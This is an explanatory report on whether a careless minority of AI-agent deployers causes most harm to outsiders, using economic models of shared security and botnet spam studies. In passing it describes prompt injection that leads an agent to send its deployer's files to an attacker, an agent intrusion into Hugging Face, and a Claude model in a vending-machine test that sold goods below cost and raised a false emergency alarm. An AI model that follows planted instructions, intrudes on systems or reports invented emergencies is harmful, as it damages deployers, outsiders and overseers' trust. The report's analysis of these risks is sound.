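# Whether the least careful deployers set the harm that autonomous agents do to others

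## What the question asks

The question is whether a careless minority of those who run AI agents causes most of the harm that agents do to outsiders and, if so, how much everyone else's care matters. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, running code or using websites. Companies and private individuals now run agents on the open internet, where the agents reach people who never asked to deal with them, as well as those people's websites and networks. Some deployers set limits, watch what their agents do and step in when something goes wrong, while others type in a goal, grant broad permissions and leave the agent unsupervised.

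The answer matters for policy because much current policy consists of advice that only careful people will follow. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced guidance called *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which it wrote with the US National Security Agency and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to *Joint Guidance*, a summary by New Zealand's NCSC-NZ, the guidance covers weaknesses in agent systems, risks from the agents' own behavior, and best practices. A bank's security team will probably read it, but a hobbyist probably won't. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, point out that consumers who run open-source agents such as OpenClaw answer to no risk or compliance department and approve their own use.

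European law has a similar gap. The AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A companion clause, reproduced in the legal archive AGORA, exempts private individuals from deployers' obligations on the same ground. Stricter duties for banks will achieve little if hobbyists do most of the damage, but focusing on the careless few is a distraction if the damage comes in small amounts from everybody, or from large and well-run companies.

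### The parties around an agent

There is no sharp line between an agent and other AI software. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper, considered a system more agentic the better it achieves complex goals in complex, changing surroundings with little direct supervision. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, also stress independent action over time with limited human oversight. Reid and colleagues offer a more mechanical test, in which an agent repeatedly plans a step, acts and observes the result. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent by this test.

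Several parties contribute to what an agent does. A model company trains the underlying AI model. Another company or an open-source project often writes the agent software, which turns the model's output into actions and gives it tools such as a browser or an email account. A host supplies the computers. All of these are suppliers, meaning that they provide what other people run agents on. The deployer, which many sources call the "operator", is the person or organization that sets an agent running and chooses its goal, tools and permissions. The recipient is the person, website or network that the agent's actions or traffic reach.

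A third party is anyone an agent harms who neither deployed it nor agreed to deal with it. Recipients and third parties overlap, but a customer who chooses to chat with a shop's agent is only a recipient. Someone who can't load a web page because an agent has overloaded the server is a third party, even though the agent never contacted them.

Knowledge and control are split along this chain. A model company understands its model best but, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, cannot foresee every risk that arises when the model is connected to particular tools in a particular setting. The deployer knows the setting but usually can't inspect the model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, nearly all of which relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Platforms on which businesses build their own agents generally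 offered safety guardrails as optional modules, which leaves much of the care to the builder.

For example, a shopkeeper might set an agent to check for changes in competitors' prices without limiting how often it checks. One competitor's server slows down under the load. The agent retries each failed request, which slows the server further. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a misconfigured price-monitoring agent sends millions of queries an hour to a stranger's service and degrades it for other users.

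Almost anyone in the chain could have prevented this. The model company could have trained the model to back off from a struggling server, the software maker could have shipped a default limit, and the host could have noticed the surge in outgoing traffic. The shopkeeper could have set a cap, and the competitor could have blocked the traffic. Shavit and colleagues discuss a similar example, in which an assistant buys a plane ticket to Japan when its user asks for cheesecake supplies. They conclude that when several parties could have stopped a harm, each can blame the others.

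The shopkeeper has little reason to be the one who acts, since the mistake harms someone else's server. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) expresses this as a formula for breaches of AI systems. Let *p* be the probability of a breach, *L* the deploying firm's loss, and *e* the loss to outsiders as a multiple of *L*. The firm expects to lose *pL*, while society as a whole expects to lose (1 + *e*)*pL*. If outsiders lose three times what the firm loses, the firm weighs only a quarter of the damage, and it may deploy more than is good for society even if it manages its own risks well.

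Liability is the usual remedy for this, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the law can hold an actor liable for a harm only if someone can trace the harm to that actor. In the price-checking case, the competitor sees the traffic but nothing that identifies the account behind it. The model company has records of the account but does not see what the agent did to the server, so neither party can link the account to the harm on its own.

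### Careless, malicious and hijacked

The shopkeeper meant no harm, but other deployers intend it and use agents for fraud, harassment or break-ins. Chocron and colleagues separate the two kinds of deployer by intent. They add that severity can't be inferred from intent, because an honest deployer's runaway agent can do more damage than a petty scammer's.

Harm done by a hijacked agent is harder to classify. An agent that browses the web may read a page where an attacker has planted instructions and follow them, for example by sending its deployer's files to the attacker. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The deployer had a legitimate purpose, and the attacker caused the harm. Whether the deployer was also careless depends on what precautions were reasonable. It was careless to give the agent access to every file if the agent needed only one folder, but perhaps not to fall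 to an attack that nobody had seen before.

A deployer is careless if it took poor precautions, and a bad outcome does not prove that it did. A careful deployer's agent will sometimes make harmful errors even when nobody attacks it, and a careless deployer may avoid harm for years by luck. Labelling deployers careless because their agents caused harm, and then concluding that careless deployers cause most of the harm, is circular.

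Intent also affects which remedies can work. A warning may be enough for the shopkeeper, who doesn't want to overload anyone's server. A scammer will ignore it and has good reason to open another account if a supplier closes the first. When attackers hijack other people's agents, better protection by deployers helps, although the attackers may just look for another agent to hijack.

### Three claims in one

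The statement that a careless few set the level of harm combines three claims, and each could be true without the others:

1. A small share of sources does most of the harm.
2. Those sources stand out because they are careless, and not because they are large, capable or attractive to attackers.
3. Acting on them would reduce total harm, and not merely move it elsewhere.

Measuring concentration means counting harm by source, and the result depends on what qualifies as a source. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could find only around 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. Harm spread evenly over those agents could still be highly concentrated by person. The result also depends on the type of harm counted. A tally of unwanted web requests mostly reflects who sends the most traffic, and a single agent that leaks a hospital's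 records barely affects it. Good evidence would attribute harm to deployers, weight it by severity, and cover unreported incidents, all of which the tracing problem makes difficult.

Even a perfect count of the harm done by each deployer's agents would not show its cause. Suppose 5 deployers out of 100 do half the harm. If all 100 run the same number of agents, each of the 5 does 19 times as much harm as the average deployer among the other 95, and something about how the 5 run their agents deserves attention. If the 5 instead run half of all the agents, their agents do no more harm on average than the others.

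Researchers who study internet abuse have run into this problem before. *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?* (Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2013 report by the security company McAfee that ranked the Netherlands third in the world for hosting botnet control servers, which attackers use to control networks of infected machines remotely. A news organization called the country a paradise for cybercriminals, and the matter reached parliament. The Dutch hosting industry replied that the country ranked high because it has a great deal of hosting.

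Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues tested how far that kind of defense goes by studying phishing sites (fake pages that collect passwords) across 45,358 hosting providers in 2015. Four measures of each provider's size or type of business explained 84% of the variation in phishing counts. They then collected more detail on 105 closely matched providers. The popularity of the hosted websites, the use of common website software, the provider's prices and other business factors explained 77% of the remaining variation, and providers that charged more had less abuse.

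The study gives strong reason not to infer carelessness from a ranking of raw abuse counts, but it is weaker evidence that care doesn't matter. Hosting providers range from tiny to enormous, so size was bound to explain most of the variation in raw counts, and one provider could still have several times the abuse of another of the same size. The study did not measure security effort directly, and a higher price may partly pay for it. For agents, useful evidence would compare harm per agent or per task between deployers of similar size doing similar work, with their precautions recorded before anything went wrong. It would also control for capability, since the agent that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 belonged to OpenAI, an experienced AI developer.

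Whether acting against the least careful deployers would reduce total harm depends on what they do next. A scammer whose account is closed may return under another name. Reid and colleagues observe that in open settings an agent can misbehave and then present itself as a different agent at its next encounter, and that identity checks cover only those who choose to adopt them. The shopkeeper has no wish to hide but still wants the prices, and might move to a supplier with looser limits. A count of closed accounts is therefore weak evidence that harm fell. The relevant measurement is total harm to recipients before and after the action, over an area wide enough and a period long enough to include any harm that moved, preferably compared with a similar group of deployers whom nobody acted on.

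All three claims could be true and everyone else's care could still matter a great deal. In the earlier example of 100 deployers with equal numbers of agents, total harm might be 100 units, with the careless 5 doing 10 units each and the other 95 about half a unit each. If the 95 did no harm, the total would fall to 50. If they became as careless as the 5, it would rise to 1,000. Concentration can therefore show, at most, that *more* care from careful deployers would bring limited gains, not that the care they already take is unimportant. This arithmetic also assumes that harms add up. In some economic models, protection depends instead on the least careful member of a group, or on whom an attacker finds easiest to hit.

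### The comparison with older internet abuse

Autonomous agents have a much shorter record than spam, infected computers and badly configured servers. Researchers have counted the sources of these older problems, and companies and governments have tried to shut them down or clean them up. The incentives were similar too. Someone with an infected home computer may not notice it sending spam to thousands of strangers, just as a shopkeeper may not notice their agent taking down a competitor's site.

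The most important difference is that an agent acts on its deployer's goal and can go wrong with no attacker involved, whereas an infected machine obeys an attacker and a clean one sends no attack traffic. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a test in which a Claude model, running an office vending machine for Anthropic, sold goods below cost and tried to alert the company's security team to an emergency that did not exist. So a careful deployer's rate of harm is low but not zero, and if careful deployers vastly outnumber careless ones, their small rates could add up to a large share of the total. Botnet figures cannot be used to estimate that share, because uninfected machines contribute nothing to them.

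Many agents may also fail at the same time. Reid and colleagues warn that when many agents run from one specification, a single flaw repeats across all of them. Infected PCs often shared flaws too, because they had the same operating system. Most leading agents depend on three model families, so a bad model update could make careful and careless deployers cause harm in the same week. A measure of how concentrated harm is among deployers would miss this if it were taken in an ordinary month. The same dependence gives the model companies more leverage over agents than any one software maker had over spam.

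An agent can also be harder to trace than an attacking computer. An internet service provider (ISP), the company that connects homes and offices to the internet, can usually match an attacking address to a customer, but a website's operator may not even know that a visitor is an agent. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 30 agents they studied published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check, while 6 presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers.

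The older evidence therefore fits some agent harms better than others. A hijacked agent resembles an infected computer because an attacker gives the orders, the owner didn't intend the harm, and the attacker can look for a replacement if the owner fixes the problem. The shopkeeper's agent resembles one much less, because nobody attacked it.

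## What economic models of shared security predict

How much a careless minority matters depends on how everyone's care combines. Economists traditionally assumed that individual contributions to a shared good add up. In a 1983 article, Jack Hirshleifer described two alternatives. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a correction to that article, gives the formula for the better known one, *X* = min *x*ᵢ, which means that the protection *X* available to everyone equals the smallest contribution *x* that any member makes.

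In 2004 Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied these ideas to computer systems, using the example of a walled city:

- Total effort: *F* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ. One wall defends the city, and its strength depends on the combined work of all the builders.
- Weakest link: *F* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). The wall varies in height, and only its lowest point matters.
- Best shot: *F* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). The city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.

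Fixing a flaw in open-source agent software is close to a best-shot problem, because everyone can install the fix once one person has written it. The dispute over careless deployers is mostly about which of the other two rules applies.

### Why the least motivated member sets the level

In Varian's model, each member *i* gains *v*ᵢ if the shared system works and pays *c*ᵢ for each unit of effort. The chance that the system works, *P*(*F*), rises with *F*, but each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. A member's expected payoff is

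*P*(*F*)*v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

A member protecting the system alone would add effort until the cost of one more unit equalled its benefit, which happens where *v*ᵢ*P*′(*x*) = *c*ᵢ. Here *P*′ is the gain in reliability from a little more effort. A member with a low ratio of benefit to cost, *v*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ, stops at a lower level of effort.

Under the minimum rule, no member will do more than the least active one, since the extra effort costs money and protects nothing. Each member also has a stopping point, beyond which more effort isn't worth the money to them. The most protection the group can settle on is therefore the stopping point of the member with the lowest benefit-cost ratio, and everyone else cuts their effort to match. The group can also settle at a lower level, even zero, because nobody gains by being the only one to do more. Varian expects the highest of these outcomes, which every member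 prefers. It is the only outcome if members choose in turn and can see earlier choices.

Under total effort, the member with the *highest* ratio supplies all the effort. It keeps adding effort past the point where the others would stop, so they gain too little from adding any and free-ride.

For example, if *P*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*x*), a member acting alone stops adding effort when reliability reaches 1 − *c*/*v*. If *c*/*v* is 0.1 for one member and 0.2 for another, reliability is 90% under total effort and 80% under weakest link. If a third member joins with a *c*/*v* of 0.5, reliability stays at 90% under total effort but drops to 50% under weakest link.

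Varian finds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow, because a new member can lower the minimum level of effort but never raise it. This decline depends on members having different costs and benefits. If these are the same for everyone, adding members leaves reliability unchanged, at the level that is best for the group.

Even a group of identical members may not stay at that level. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) considers what happens if each member has a small chance of giving up on protection. If that chance is 1%, the probability that at least one member gives up is 63% in a group of 100 and over 99% in a group of 500. Members who foresee this stop protecting the system and spend their money on limiting their own losses, for example by keeping backups. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) similarly finds that when firms'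 risks depend on one another, either every firm invests in protection or none does, over a wide range of costs and risks.

Varian's members all want the shared system to work, but a deployer of AI agents may not. A hobbyist, for example, may gain nothing from the safety of the strangers their agent bothers. Their *v*ᵢ is then near zero, and their rational choice under any of the rules is to make almost no effort. The rules still determine how much harm a given amount of carelessness does.

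### Fines and standards of care

Varian also asks which legal rule would make members take the right amount of care. Under total effort, the answer is to fine the member who can prevent failure most cheaply, by an amount equal to everyone else's losses. With two members, of whom member 1 has the lower costs, a fine of *v*₂ changes member 1's payoff to

*P* *v*₁ − (1 − *P*)*v*₂ − *c*₁*x*₁

Member 1 now stops where (*v*₁ + *v*₂)*P*′ = *c*₁, which is the best point for the two members together. Legal scholars call this member the least-cost avoider. In the price-checking example, the least-cost avoider might be the software maker rather than the shopkeeper, because the software maker could have set a default limit once for every user.

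Courts usually award damages to the victim, and a victim who expects full compensation has no reason to take care. In Varian's model, this does no harm under total effort, because the member who can prevent harm at the lowest cost should do all the work anyway. Under weakest link, however, it leaves every member unprotected, because protection depends on the member who does the least, and the compensated victim does nothing.

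For weakest-link problems, Varian therefore recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and only members who fall short of it pay damages. The right standard *z* satisfies (*v*₁ + *v*₂)*P*′(*z*) = *c*₁ + *c*₂. If member 2 meets it, member 1 will not exceed it, because the extra effort would achieve nothing. Member 1 will not stay below it either, because another unit of effort there costs only *c*₁ and saves member 1 more than *c*₁ + *c*₂ in expected losses and damages. The standard also gives a target to members who might otherwise settle at a low level of effort.

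The negligence rule also works under total effort, so it is attractive when nobody is sure which model of shared security applies. But it requires more work from a court, which has to find out how careful the deployer was. Neither a fine nor a negligence rule will deter a deployer who can't pay or is out of the court's reach.

### When the attacker picks the easiest target

A burglar who finds one unlocked house on a street will rob that house, and the neighbors lose nothing. Grossklags and colleagues call this the weakest-target game. Each member starts with wealth *M*. An attack comes with probability *p* and causes a loss *L*. Members can buy protection *e* at a price of *b* per unit and insurance *s*, such as backups, at a price of *c* per unit, with *e* and *s* both between 0 and 1. A member's payoff is

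*M* − *pL*(1 − *s*) − *be* − *cs*, if its protection is the lowest in the group

*M* − *be* − *cs*, otherwise

No fixed set of protection levels is stable here, because the least protected member can escape the attacker by protecting itself slightly more than someone else, and a member far above the minimum can save money by protecting itself less. In the only equilibrium, members choose their protection levels at random, so nobody can predict how much is enough.

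Grossklags and colleagues find that members nearly always spend more on protection at this equilibrium than would be best for the group. If insurance costs more than it saves and full protection costs at least as much as the expected loss *pL*, their equations imply that each member is worse off by *pL* on average, as if it were the target every time. With ten members and an expected loss of $100, the group loses $1,000, of which $100 is damage from the attacker and $900 is spending on protection. A central planner would leave one member unprotected as a "sacrificial lamb" and have the others protect themselves only slightly, for a total loss of about $100. The unprotected member could be a decoy computer.

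This result doesn't carry over to third parties. Grossklags and colleagues give spam as a reason an attacker might look for the easiest target, since almost any machine can send it. But the payoff function includes only members' losses, and the people who receive the spam are not members. They get as much of it from a sacrificed machine as from any other. Private spending on protection is partly wasted from their point of view too, because it affects whose machine sends the spam more than how much arrives.

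Outsiders benefit only if even the easiest target becomes hard for an attacker to use. In a second version of the game, protection lowers the attacker's chance of success against the weakest member, and an attack fails if every member of the group is fully protected. Full protection by everyone is then an equilibrium, as long as protection costs no more than insurance.

### A small laboratory test

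These predictions assume that people understand their situation and calculate well. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang tested that assumption in *Predicted and Observed User Behavior in the Weakest-Link Security Game*, using a pilot study with students at the University of California, Berkeley. Two pairs and one group of three played for 150 rounds of five seconds each, with an attack about every third round. Players set their protection with one slider and their insurance with another. They found out whether an attack had occurred, but the experimenters did not tell them how many people were playing, what the others chose, or that the lowest protection applied to everyone.

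No group settled on either of the outcomes that theory predicted, which were equal protection without insurance and full insurance without protection. One pair reached high protection but kept paying for insurance even though few attacks got through. In the group of three, one player quickly settled on low protection and high insurance, and another never adapted to the resulting exposure.

Seven students are too few to establish much, and other experiments have supported the theory better. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, had players move in turn and found, as theory predicts, the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. But people who deploy agents are probably more like the Berkeley students, because they may notice their own incidents but rarely see how careful others are. The equilibrium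 calculations are therefore a poor guide to how much care deployers will take.

### Attackers who work at scale

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) starts from the fact that most people are not in constant trouble, though they would be if internet security depended on the weakest link. The paper cites a survey in which 90% of users shared passwords across accounts, along with estimates that criminals hijack the accounts of fewer than 5% of users a year.

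Their explanation is that criminals are far too few to study each user and find that person's weak point. A criminal instead picks one method and tries it on a large number of people. The method is worth running only if

(1 − *q*) Σ *P*ᵢ*G*ᵢ > *C*

Here *q* is the chance that a bank or other service stops the theft, *P*ᵢ is the chance that user *i* falls for the method, *G*ᵢ is what the criminal gains from that user, and *C* is the cost of trying it on everyone. Each user's care reduces one term of the sum. If enough users are careful, the total drops below *C* and the criminal gives up the method, which protects the careless users too.

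Carelessness is fairly safe as long as few other people are careless in the same way. Suppose that 1% of bank customers use their dog's name as their password, that software can discover the dog's name for 1% of people, and that it can discover the bank username for 1%. The method then opens one account in a million, and if 100 criminals have the same idea, they have to share those accounts.

Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, adds the cost of finding victims. Suppose one person in 100 is a profitable victim, and a criminal has clues that pick out profitable victims correctly 90% of the time. If only one person in 100,000 were profitable, the same clues would be right 0.09% of the time. Rare weaknesses therefore mostly go unexploited, even when the tools to exploit them exist.

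Florêncio and Herley make a strong case that the least careful victims do not determine how much crime there is, but their argument applies less well to the least careful sources of harm.

This model fits best when an attacker hijacks agents to rob their own deployers. Someone who plants instructions on a web page needs enough agents to visit the page, follow the instructions and have access to something worth stealing. Careful deployers make the attack less profitable, which also protects careless ones. But this protection depends on deployers being careless in different ways. Many agents share the same few models, so an instruction that works on one may work on many.

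The argument is much weaker when an attacker wants a machine or an agent to harm somebody else. Florêncio and Herley assume that a criminal gains at most what the victim loses. They set aside the case of a computer that sends spam, where the criminal may gain a lot while the owner hardly notices. Almost any computer can send spam, so the criminal doesn't need to search for a profitable victim. Herley cites a market price of roughly $100 to $180 per thousand infected machines in developed countries, or less than 20 cents each. At such prices, a majority of careful owners does little to make attacks on the careless ones unprofitable.

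The argument fails altogether for accidents. The shopkeeper's agent overloads a competitor's server whether or not anyone profits, so there is no threshold below which the harm stops.

Attacks have also become cheaper. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that cyberattacks used to be limited because attackers didn't have enough human labor to exploit every vulnerability. AI can do some of that work, which lowers *C* and makes more methods profitable. In Varian's short model of attack and defense, the attacker gives up if attacking costs more, relative to the potential gain, than defending does. If attacking costs relatively less, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can. As attack costs fall, more people end up in the second situation, so careless users may be able to free-ride less than they could in 2011.

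### Why "one failure is enough" is not a weakest link

It is tempting to say that agents create a weakest-link problem because a single bad one can take down a website or leak a hospital's records. But if agents fail independently, and agent *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means that the terms (1 − *p*ᵢ) are multiplied together. When the probabilities *p*ᵢ are small, 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ) is close to their sum.

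Suppose that 100 agents can read a hospital's records. One careless deployer's agent has a 5% chance of leaking them in a year, and the other 99 have a 0.1% chance each. The chance of a leak is about 14%. Removing the careless agent reduces it to about 9%, while making the other 99 perfect reduces it to 5%. The careless agent is 50 times as likely to leak the records as any other agent, but it accounts for only about a third of the risk. Under a weakest-link rule, improving the other 99 would not reduce the risk at all.

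In Varian's version of total effort, a strong builder can make up for a lazy one, but in this kind of addition, no amount of care by a bank makes a hobbyist's agent safer. The version in *Secure or Insure?* comes closer, since protection there equals the *average* effort and no member can do more than its full share. Incentives in that version are poor because each of *N* members gets back only 1/*N* of the benefit of its own protection. A member therefore gains from protecting only if *pL* exceeds *bN*, whereas the group gains as soon as *pL* exceeds *b*.

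The minimum rule applies only if a shared barrier fails at its lowest point or an attacker looks for the weakest member. A levee meets the first condition because floodwater comes over it at the lowest point. An intruder has to search for the weakest member, but if ten firms' agents share access to one database, an intruder who can identify the least protected agent gets everything in it.

*The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models such a search over time. In each round the attacker uses the cheapest attack that still works, and the defender, who knows only roughly which attacks are cheap, can then fix that weakness. In one setting with 25 possible attacks, a defender who must choose all defenses in advance buys 12 and suffers attacks in 2.4% of rounds. A defender who can add defenses later starts with 9 and suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds, but earns a 53% return on security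 spending instead of 31%.

So it can be sensible for a company to wait for attacks to reveal its vulnerabilities. Böhme and Moore point out that this calculation leaves out what insecurity costs other people. A deployer who waits for an agent's first incident before setting limits saves money in the same way, but the incident may harm someone else.

### How much harm 2% of deployers could do

Where harms add up, the careless share of the total depends on two numbers. Let *f* be the fraction of deployments that are careless, and let *r* be the relative harm rate, meaning how many times more harm an average careless deployment does than an average careful one. The careless share of all harm is

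*fr* / (*fr* + 1 − *f*)

Suppose 200 of 10,000 deployments (2%) are careless and the average careful deployment causes one unit of harm. The harm rates below are illustrations, not measurements.

| Relative harm rate | Harm from 200 careless deployments | Harm from 9,800 careful deployments | Careless share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 9,800 | 17% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 9,800 | 51% |
| 200 | 40,000 | 9,800 | 80% |

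If the careless 2% have ten times the harm rate of the careful majority, the majority still causes five-sixths of the harm. The careless 2% would have to be about 49 times as harmful to cause half of it, and nearly 200 times as harmful to cause 80%.

If 200 of 10,000 deployers are careless and each causes 50 times as much harm as a careful one, the two groups cause about the same total harm. Halving the harm rate of either group would cut the overall total by about a quarter, so the better target is whichever group is easier to change. Persuading 200 deployers takes less work than persuading 9,800, provided someone can identify the 200. If another 200 became careless, total harm would rise by about half.

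The result depends on where a study draws the line between careful and careless. If 10% of deployments count as careless and they cause harm at 10 times the rate of the rest, they account for 53% of the harm, about the same as 2% of deployments at 50 times the rate. A finding that careless deployers cause half the harm is therefore of little use unless the study also reports *f*, the fraction of deployments it counts as careless.

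### What should happen when the worst sources go

The rules make different predictions about what follows when someone removes the worst sources, and about whether more care by the majority helps.

| Rule | If someone removes the worst sources | If the careful majority takes more care |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort, with harms that add up | Harm falls by roughly their share and stays down | Harm falls in proportion to the majority's share |
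| Weakest link | Protection rises to the level of the next-worst member | Nothing changes |
| Weakest target | The attacker moves to the next-easiest member | Nothing changes while easy targets remain |
| Best shot | Nothing changes | Protection rises only if the best member improves |
| Attacks at scale (Florêncio and Herley) | Little changes until the attack stops paying, and then it ends | The same, and careless members benefit too |

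In the weakest-link model, the gain from removing the worst member depends on how much worse it is than the next worst. The gain is large if one member is far worse than all the others and negligible if hundreds are about equally bad. So if a study found no improvement from removing one bad source, removing several hundred could still produce a large improvement.

The weakest-target rule predicts displacement, in which harm reappears elsewhere. Measured abuse would drop and then recover, with the new abuse coming from members that attackers had previously left alone. Böhme and Moore describe attackers who concentrate on the most irresponsible ISPs and move on once an ISP cleans up or shuts down.

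Displacement may be incomplete, because moving takes time and money. If the removed sources caused a share *S* of the harm and a fraction *m* of that harm comes back elsewhere, the total falls by *S*(1 − *m*). For example, if careless sources caused 51% of the harm and 60% of that harm returns after they are removed, the total falls by about 20%. Where replacements cost less than 20 cents each, *m* is likely to be high unless the removals also make replacements harder to find.

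Where someone intervenes may matter as much as which sources are worst. *Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware* (2012), a simulation study by Steven Hofmeyr and colleagues, compared ways for ISPs to act against infected computers. Action by the top 0.2% of networks did more good than action by 30% of networks chosen at random. These networks matter because so much of the internet depends on them, and the result does not depend on their being careless. The simulation also suggested that some policies could help in the short term but do harm in the long term.

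For agents, the models predict different results for different kinds of harm. If suppliers cut off careless deployers such as the shopkeeper, accidental overloads should fall and stay down, except for those caused by deployers who move to a laxer supplier. Abuse by people who hijack agents should fall for a while, then return as they move on to the next easiest agents to hijack.

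## Counts of infected computers and devices

Researchers have counted the machines in botnets since the 2000s, and their counts are some of the best evidence on whether a few sources cause most of the harm. An attacker builds a botnet by exploiting software flaws or tricking people into running a malicious program. The program runs without the owner's knowledge and lets the attacker control the computer remotely (Asghari, 2010, *Botnet Mitigation and the Role of ISPs*).

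A botnet can send enormous amounts of spam even though each machine sends only a little, so an ISP that limits each customer's outgoing mail will often miss it. A botnet can also knock a website offline with a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. The attacker orders every machine to send traffic to the site at once, and the site becomes too busy to serve its real visitors.

### A spam trap and 138 million addresses

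A spam trap is an internet domain with email addresses that nobody has ever published or used. Legitimate senders have no reason to write to these addresses, so nearly everything that arrives is spam. The trap records the IP address of each machine that connects to it. Security companies estimated in the late 2000s that botnets sent 80% to 90% of all spam, so most of the recorded IP addresses probably led to an infected machine.

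In *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (2010), van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues analyzed data from a spam trap that had received 63 billion messages and connection attempts from about 138 million IP addresses between 2005 and 2008. They looked up which network each address belonged to when it sent the spam, then matched the networks by hand to 200 ISPs that held most of the market in 40 countries.

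In 2008, 10 ISPs accounted for around 30% of the addresses worldwide that sent spam to the trap, and 50 ISPs accounted for more than half. Adding the other 150 ISPs raised the share by only 8 percentage points. Estimates of the number of ISPs in the world at the time ranged from 4,000 to 100,000.

Van Eeten and colleagues found that the 200 established ISPs held 77% to 82% of the spam sources in their own countries. This ruled out another possibility they had considered, that most infected machines sat in the networks of small, short-lived or criminal ISPs that governments could not easily reach. The list of the biggest sources was also fairly stable, with 34 ISPs in the top 50 in all four years. Those 34 ranged in size from about 480,000 subscribers to 44.3 million.

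These companies were well known, but they didn't necessarily do much about infections. In earlier research, van Eeten and Bauer found that one ISP with more than four million customers contacted about 1,000 of them a month. Security researchers typically estimated that 5% of connected machines were infected, which would have meant about 200,000 infected machines at that ISP. Even a 1% rate would have meant 40,000.

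Asghari, who used the same spam data, attributes this to ISPs' incentives. Other networks may block an ISP that sends too much spam, so it has some reason to act. But contacting customers leads to support calls and possible legal trouble, so most ISPs acted only against the most aggressive bots. In this respect they resembled the shopkeeper with the price-checking agent, since most of the damage fell on people who were not their customers.

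### What a count of addresses gets wrong

The 138 million is a count of addresses, and the number of infected machines could be higher or lower. Several computers in a home or office usually share one address, so the count can miss infected machines. ISPs also give many customers a new address from time to time, so one infected machine can appear in the count many times.

A later study shows how much changing addresses can inflate a count. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reported that 55.4 million addresses searched for new victims for Mirai over seven months, although the botnet never had more than about 600,000 infected devices at once. Part of the gap exists because devices joined and left during that time, but the researchers warn that raw address counts are a poor measure of a botnet's size.

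These errors differ from one ISP to another, so they could make two equally infected networks look very different. To check for this, Van Eeten and colleagues repeated the analysis with daily averages, because most machines keep the same address for a day, and looked at how much spam came from each address. An address shared by many infected machines should send a lot of spam, while a machine that keeps changing its address should send little from each one. The main patterns held up under both checks.

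Other gaps are harder to close. A spam trap cannot detect infected machines that never send spam, and it undercounts infected machines at ISPs that block customers from sending mail directly. Van Eeten and colleagues point out that such blocking is a recommended precaution, so an ISP partly deserves the better ranking it gets from it.

### Size or carelessness

The top ISPs might dominate the count simply because of their size, like the Dutch hosting industry in McAfee's ranking. For example, if the 10 ISPs with 30% of the spam sources served 35% of the world's internet customers, they would have fewer spam sources per customer than average.

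Van Eeten and colleagues found that an ISP's number of customers explained 43% of the variation in its number of spam sources, with both on a logarithmic scale. The number of internet users in a country explained around 70% of the variation between countries.

Larger ISPs had slightly fewer infected machines per customer than smaller ones, though the relationship was weak (rank correlation −0.17). Many people in the industry believed the reverse, reasoning that a very large ISP can get away with carelessness because it is too big for other networks to block. Van Eeten and colleagues suspect that this belief came from repeatedly seeing the same big names on lists of the worst offenders. They speculate that large ISPs had lower infection rates because their size forced them to automate the handling of abuse.

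But even ISPs with similar numbers of customers typically differed about a hundredfold in how many infected machines they had. Within the United States or Germany, where ISPs operate under the same national laws, the difference was still at least tenfold. Van Eeten and colleagues conclude that ISPs have considerable freedom to decide how much to do about botnets.

This hundredfold range is the study's best evidence that carelessness matters, but it is not a measure of carelessness. The researchers had no direct data on what each ISP did about infections, and the ISPs' customers also differed. In simple comparisons, infections per customer were higher in countries with more pirated software and lower in countries with more education, although neither result held in every version of the analysis. A model that combined several such factors explained about 36% of the variation. The rest reflects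 the ISPs' own efforts as well as attackers' choices, counting errors and anything else the model left out.

In the phishing study by Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, size and type of business explained 84% of the variation between hosting providers, which shows how far abuse can concentrate for reasons other than carelessness. One provider had nearly 9% of all the phishing domains in the main dataset, while at least half of the 45,358 providers had none. The 84% isn't directly comparable with the 43% for ISPs, because a few giant providers dominate the phishing calculation, whereas the logarithmic scale in the ISP calculation gives a small ISP as much weight as a large one.

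That study also shows that dividing abuse by a convenient measure of size is not enough. The number of internet addresses a provider held explained only 22% of the variation in phishing. A provider with ten times as many addresses had, on average, only about 3.3 times as many phishing sites. This is partly because many of the largest address holders are broadband companies that host few websites. Ranking providers by phishing sites per address would make those companies look good because of their line of business.

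Measuring infected home computers against an ISP's number of customers makes more sense than measuring phishing sites against the number of addresses. It is still imperfect, because an ISP that serves offices may have many more computers per customer than one that serves homes.

### Hosting companies that tolerate crime

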